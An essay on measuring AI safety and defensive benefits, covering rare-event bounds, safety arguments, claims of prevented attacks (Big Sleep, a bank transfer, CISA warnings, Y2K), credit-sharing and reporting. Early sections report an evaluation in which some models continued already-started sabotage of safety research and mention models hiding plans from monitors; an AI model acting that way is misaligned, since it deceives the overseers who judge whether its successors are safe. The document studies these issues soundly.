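The most serious harms that alignment research aims to prevent, such as an AI system escaping human control, offer no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Tests in which nothing goes wrong can still put an upper limit on the risk. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

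(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is about e^(−*np*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, 3,000 tests without an event give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the event's rate. If a model carries out 10 million tasks a day, that bound still allows 10,000 events daily. Reducing the bound to one event a year would take about 11 billion tests without an event, or as many tasks as the model performs in three years.

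The bound is also too low if the tests are not independent. Running 100 scenarios 30 times each produces 3,000 results, but if the model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. If the graders miss some events and detect only 60% of them, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

A bound on how often a model sabotages research applies only to the conditions tested, however many tests are run. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether a model working as a research assistant in a simulated AI company will sabotage safety research. A model that did so could make an unsafe successor look safe. In a later round of tests, AISI found no unprompted sabotage in any model. But when the tests began with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus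 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

The rule of three also cannot show that a new method helped. If 1,000 tests with the method and 1,000 without it all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% either way, so the method might have prevented a serious risk or had no effect. Evaluators can instead measure a more common warning sign, such as how often a model continues sabotage, but then they have to assume that reducing it also reduces the rare disaster.

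Agents that need a score to improve have the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or very rare, and that others may appear only after days of work. They suggest forecasting the next model's failures from those of earlier models, and estimating the probability of very rare failures without waiting for one to occur. Either could help, but researchers can check such forecasts only against failures that eventually occur.

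### Judging research by understanding or safety arguments

Some people would therefore judge alignment research on catastrophic risks by how much it improves our understanding of AI systems or strengthens the argument that a particular system is safe. A safety argument sets out why a system should not cause serious harm in a given setting and what evidence supports each step. On this view, research has value if it replaces a doubtful assumption with a tested one. For example, a developer might assume that a model cannot hide its plans from a monitor, and an experiment might show when it can.

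Counting the tests in which a model doesn't misbehave measures only its behavior under the conditions tested. Researchers who understand why a model misbehaves may be able to predict what it will do in other conditions. They can test that understanding by writing down their predictions before trying the model in a new setting.

But an argument that convinces reviewers is a surrogate for safety. To meet the Prentice condition, two systems with equally convincing arguments would have to be equally safe, whether people or AI agents had done the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives reasons to doubt this, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Training and selection favour work that reviewers accept, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of errors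 or rely on arguments that people cannot evaluate.

Several AI reviewers may add less protection than the same number of independent reviewers, because models with the same training can share blind spots. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 20% when they always make the same mistakes. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found many of the weaknesses that the human experts considered important, but listed them among minor complaints. Both papers they reviewed were poor, so the study could not show whether they would have recognised good work.

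Developers can test this kind of research without waiting for a disaster. One team could train 40 models and plant a hidden fault in half of them, such as a tendency to sabotage code under certain conditions. Other researchers would then judge which models were safe. Half of these researchers, chosen at random, would use the agents' new method, and the rest would use existing tools. The differences between the two groups in how many faults they caught and how many sound models they wrongly rejected would measure how much the method helped. The test would not give a probability of catastrophe, because natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

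## Testing claims of prevented incidents, dividing credit and reporting the result

Trials and planted faults measure how well a defence works on average. Companies and governments also announce individual cases in which an AI system or a warning supposedly stopped an attack. Such a case can show that a defence is able to prevent harm, but not how often it does, because organisations publicise successes more readily than failures. An evaluator can test a single claim with five questions.

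| Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was an attacker present? | Traces of an intrusion or of preparations for one | A flaw that somebody might have used |
| Did the attacker have the means? | An attack that works on the target's actual systems | A high severity score |
| Would another safeguard have stopped it? | What the ordinary checks decided before staff saw the AI system's alert | The fact that no other alarm had gone off yet |
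| What loss would have followed? | The cost of similar attacks that succeeded, after any recovery | The largest sum at risk |
| Who says so? | An outside body that has seen the evidence | The company that sells the tool |

The first four answers combine into an estimate:

expected harm avoided = P(attack) × P(attacker has the means) × P(no other safeguard works) × loss

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. If all three are 80%, the expected harm avoided is about half of the loss. How far to trust these numbers depends on who makes the claim.

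### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Big Sleep is a Google AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws. In July 2025, *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) claimed that Big Sleep had discovered a flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database, that was "known only to threat actors and was at risk of being exploited". Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild.

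According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day but could not tell which flaw they meant to use. Other Google staff used Big Sleep to narrow it down. This is better evidence than most claims of prevention have, because Google suspected an attack before the AI system found anything. But Google would not identify the attackers or describe the signs, so outsiders can't check whether Big Sleep found the same flaw the attackers had.

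Experts disagree about what an attacker could have done with the flaw, CVE-2025-6965. A query that refers to more than 32,767 columns makes an internal counter turn negative, and SQLite may then write to the wrong part of memory. An attacker could use this to run their own code, according to Google's technical advisory, quoted in *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025). *CVE-2025-6965*, an assessment by the Linux vendor Red Hat, reports no known evidence of that and says an attacker would typically need to send SQLite their own queries, which most applications prevent. Those controls might have stopped the attack, unless the attackers had already found an application without them.

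The public record cannot show whether Google prevented an attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* noted that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws contained none in SQLite. In April 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the catalogue, listed a demonstration of an attack on this flaw but no real attack, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025). We would expect the same entries whether Google had stopped an attack or nobody had planned one.

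Big Sleep's own contribution was probably to save time. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, explains that a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. Google's staff might therefore have found the flaw without Big Sleep, in which case it prevented harm only if the attack would have come before they found it. Google has not said how much time Big Sleep saved or when the attack was expected.

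SQLite's developers fixed the flaw within about two days of Google's report on June 28. But SQLite is built into other products, whose makers then had to update them, and Google has not said whether the intended targets had installed the fix. Google's account is plausible, but it gives no basis for estimating the harm avoided.

### The $1.5 million bank transfer

Mythos Preview helped a Glasswing bank stop a $1.5 million transfer. An attacker was almost certainly behind it, since Anthropic reports spoof phone calls as well as a hijacked email account. It is less certain whether the bank's other safeguards would have stopped the transfer anyway, and how much money the bank would have recovered if they hadn't. If the bank's ordinary checks stop 60% of such transfers, and it recovers 30% of the money when they fail, the expected harm avoided is 0.4 × 0.7 × $1.5 million, or $420,000.

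Both percentages are invented, because Anthropic's account is one sentence long and does not name the bank. The bank could measure the first percentage by having its fraud staff record a decision on each suspicious payment before they see the AI system's alert. After a year, it would know how many frauds only the AI system had caught and how many genuine payments the system had wrongly held up.

### The US ransomware warnings

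CISA makes a much larger claim for its early-warning programme. Criminals who break into a network often wait hours or days before encrypting or stealing its data. Romans's *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* describes how researchers and security companies tell CISA about early signs of an intrusion so that its staff can warn the victim in time. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA had sent 4,300 warnings by August 2025 and estimated that they had saved victims more than $9 billion in disruption, incident-response costs and litigation.

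That is about $2.1 million for every warning, including any that the recipient ignored or that came too late, and more than $3 billion a year. For comparison, the US Treasury valued reported ransomware incidents in 2021 at $886 million, though reporting was mostly voluntary and the two figures may cover different costs. DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, gives the same $9 billion estimate but describes the warnings as "potentially preventing" the damage. Neither account explains how CISA calculated the estimate.

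Some of the warnings clearly helped. Romans reports that CISA warned more than 60 organisations in early 2023 and confirmed that "many" of them removed the intruders before any encryption or theft. But "many" doesn't tell us what share of them did, and some victims might have noticed the intruders without a warning.

CISA's *2023 Year In Review* says that one warning prevented a $350 million attack on a mass-transit organisation. It also describes a $60 million attack that a Fortune 500 company suffered. A transit shutdown could cost far more than $60 million if losses to passengers are counted, but CISA does not say what the $350 million includes.

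The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, has asked CISA's parent department to measure whether its help reduces the risk of ransomware. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), as of July 2026 the department had survey results showing that users of a scanning service were generally satisfied, but it had not shown that it measures how effective the ransomware warnings are.

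CISA could make a better estimate without withholding warnings from anyone. It could compare organisations it warned promptly with similar ones it warned late for reasons unrelated to them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that one employee sent all the warnings, so some were probably late because that employee was busy. Organisations that ignored a warning would be a poor comparison group, because they probably have weaker security in general. If 10% of the promptly warned group and 30% of the late group suffered an attack, prompt warnings would have prevented about 20 attacks per 100 organisations, or 860 if CISA sent all 4,300 warnings promptly. For the warnings to have saved $9 billion, each prevented attack would have had to cost about $10.5 million.

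### The preparedness paradox

If people respond to a warning and avert a disaster, others may conclude that there was never any danger. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the year-2000 computer bug is a well-known example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900 and miscalculate ages, expiry dates and schedules. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparing at around $300 billion worldwide, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

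Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent on the Y2K problem. Italy and much of Eastern Europe did far less than the United States or Australia and had no serious failures either. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of the failures to occur in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, but there were no reports of critical systems failing. Quiggin would have repaired a few essential systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed.

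The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) replies that large companies in Italy and Spain did prepare, and that countries that started early helped the others. If so, Italy is a poor comparison group, because it benefited from other countries' repairs. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait for that help too. Australia could have waited, but if every country had done so, there would have been less to learn from.

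Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, defends the repairs. Thomas led Deloitte's international year-2000 services and so has an interest in the answer, but he cites cases where people saw what unrepaired systems did. When Chrysler set the clocks at one plant forward to December 31, 1999, the security system let nobody in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates. Of those, 4%, or roughly three controllers, had faults, and any of them could have stopped production.

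Thomas also describes two aluminium plants that ran the same software. At the end of 1996, a date error shut down one plant's control system and damaged its equipment. Staff at the other plant heard about it in time to override the system and avoid the same losses. The error involved a leap year rather than two-digit years, but a real failure at a near-identical plant is much better evidence of what a warning prevented than the absence of failures on 1 January 2000.

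These cases show that the danger was real, but not that spending $300 billion was sensible. Without the test, Chrysler would have discovered its problem in January 2000 and might have fixed it within hours or days, so the repair prevented that interruption rather than a permanent shutdown. Advance repairs were easiest to justify where a failure could injure people or destroy equipment. Quiggin points out that Australia never compared the programme's costs with its benefits. Organisations could have learned a lot by leaving a random sample of low-risk systems unrepaired and counting how many failed.

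### Crediting a defence because nothing happened

The opposite mistake is to treat a year with few incidents as proof that a defence worked. Quiggin observes that officials could always attribute the lack of year-2000 problems to their own repairs. They also had good reason to overspend, since they risked blame for a failure but not for an unnecessary repair.

A quiet year is weak evidence when serious attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance of a serious attack each year, and we think a new AI tool is equally likely to halve that risk or do nothing. The chance of a year without an attack is 97.5% if the tool works and 95% if it doesn't. After one quiet year, the probability that the tool works is

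0.975 ÷ (0.975 + 0.95) = 50.6%

Even ten quiet years would raise it to only 56%. A single quiet year is similarly weak evidence that the hospital was never in danger. The hospital would learn more from logs showing, for example, that the tool had stopped 12 intruders who had got past every other defence.

### Dividing credit between safeguards

Organisations usually have several safeguards, and more than one supplier may claim the same prevented attack. Suppose a company faces 100 attacks. Safeguard A would stop 60 on its own, safeguard B would stop 50, and together they would stop 80. Either one could have stopped 30 of those 80, only A another 30, and only B the remaining 20.

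| Way of assigning credit | A | B | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 60 | 50 | 110 | Which should a company with no safeguards buy first? |
| But-for | 30 | 20 | 50 | What would the company lose by removing one? |
| Shapley | 45 | 35 | 80 | How should the two share the credit? |

Stand-alone credit counts the 30 shared attacks twice, so its total is higher than the number of attacks. But-for credit is the number of extra attacks that would succeed if the company removed one safeguard and kept the other. It leaves out the shared attacks, because the remaining safeguard would still stop them.

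The Shapley value, from game theory, is a safeguard's average contribution over every order in which the company could have added its safeguards. A stops 60 attacks if it comes first and adds 30 if it comes second, for an average of 45. B stops 50 or adds 20, for an average of 35. For *n* safeguards, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *v*(*S*) is the number of attacks that a set of safeguards *S* would stop, and the sum covers every set that leaves out safeguard *i*.

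A company deciding whether to keep B should use the but-for figure of 20. If B costs more than those 20 attacks would, the company should drop it. It must then recalculate A's but-for credit, which rises from 30 to 60 once B is gone. Removing both would let through 80 more attacks, not the 50 obtained by adding their original but-for figures. Shapley values suit tasks such as dividing a bonus between two teams, because they add up to the 80 attacks actually stopped. They do not predict what would happen if the company removed a safeguard.

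Defensive uplift is a form of but-for credit, since it compares protection with and without the AI system. In the SQLite case, suppose Google's staff had a 60% chance of finding the flaw in time from the threat intelligence alone, and Big Sleep had no chance without that intelligence. If Big Sleep and the threat intelligence together were certain to succeed, Big Sleep's but-for credit is 0.4 of a prevented attack, and the threat intelligence's is 1. Their Shapley values are 0.2 and 0.8. Google should use the 0.4 when deciding whether to keep using Big Sleep.

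These calculations require an estimate of how each combination of safeguards would perform. Ten safeguards have 1,024 possible combinations, and a company will have used only a few. Simulated attacks can provide estimates for some of the others.

### A one-page reporting form

A standard form makes missing evidence easy to see. The example below has separate columns for Anthropic's open-source scanning and Mosk's study of 13 firms with early access to Mythos Preview, because the two cover different software and periods.

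| Entry | Open-source scanning | 13 firms with early access |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Totals to November 2, 2026 | Flaws published from April 2026 |
| Findings | 37,966 candidates | Not public |
| Verified findings | 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed | Not public |
| Fixes | 629, from 5,087 reports | About 36 more flaws published per firm each month, most of them presumably fixed |
| Installed fixes | Unknown | Unknown |
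| Comparison | None, only a model of who would find each flaw first | 267 Chinese firms for published flaws, and 26 other large firms for attacks |
| Estimate and range | About 1 to 25 flaws closed that attackers would have found first within three years | 34% fewer flaws used within three months (95% interval: 68% fewer to 38% more) |
| Deductions | Not measured across the programme | Outages, labour and displacement not measured |
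| Main unknown | How often attackers find such flaws | Whether any benefit will appear after the first few months |
| Who checked | Outside firms reviewed 17% of candidates, and VulnCheck examined the public ledger | Mosk, an academic, used public data |

The range of 1 to 25 is the 629 fixes multiplied by one to 40 pre-empted flaws per 1,000 fixes. It is a gross figure and assumes that every user installs every fix. Neither column supports an estimate of harm avoided in dollars, and an evaluator should leave that entry blank rather than use a number from the other column. Applying the 34% fall to the open-source fixes, for example, would be meaningless.

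### How targets distort the counts

Rewarding a team for a number gives it a reason to change what it records. A team with a target for findings can report one flaw as five, and one with a target for its fix rate can avoid reporting flaws that are hard to fix. If maintainers fix 80 of the 160 flaws a team reports, its fix rate is 50%. Leaving out 60 of the unfixed flaws would raise the rate to 80% without making anyone safer. A target for prevented incidents may be the easiest to meet dishonestly, because the team can assume that more attacks would have succeeded without its work.

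Large numbers can also mislead even when reported honestly. CISA runs a service that stops federal computers from connecting to known malicious addresses. The service blocked 900 million connections in 2023 and 1.26 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to CISA's *2024 Year in Review* and the previous year's edition. One infected computer may try the same address thousands of times, and the increase could reflect more infections, a longer list of addresses or more computers using the service.

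Evaluators can limit these distortions by setting the definitions before the work starts and having someone outside the team apply them. They can also pair each target with a count that would get worse if people gamed it. A team with a target for its fix rate, for example, should also report how many verified flaws it has not yet passed on.

### What outsiders can audit

Outsiders can directly check fixes in open-source software, such as the repair of the SQLite flaw, because the code and its history are public. They can also check CVE dates and repeat any comparison that uses public catalogues of exploited flaws.

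Auditors need the organisation's cooperation to check verified findings, fixes in private code and most installation figures, but they can check a random sample instead of everything. If an auditor picks 100 findings at random and confirms 90, the true rate across all the findings is probably between 83% and 94%. The auditor must choose the sample, since the organisation could otherwise pick its best cases.

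An auditor can check whether the evaluators chose their comparison before seeing the results, and can recalculate the estimate under other assumptions, although nobody can verify what would have happened without the AI system.

Evidence about attackers is often secret because publishing it could reveal how investigators are watching them. A company in Google's position could show the evidence to a government agency or an independent expert, who would state publicly which of the five questions can be answered from it. The company could also publish a hash of its files at the time, as Anthropic does for undisclosed flaws, and release the files once that is safe.
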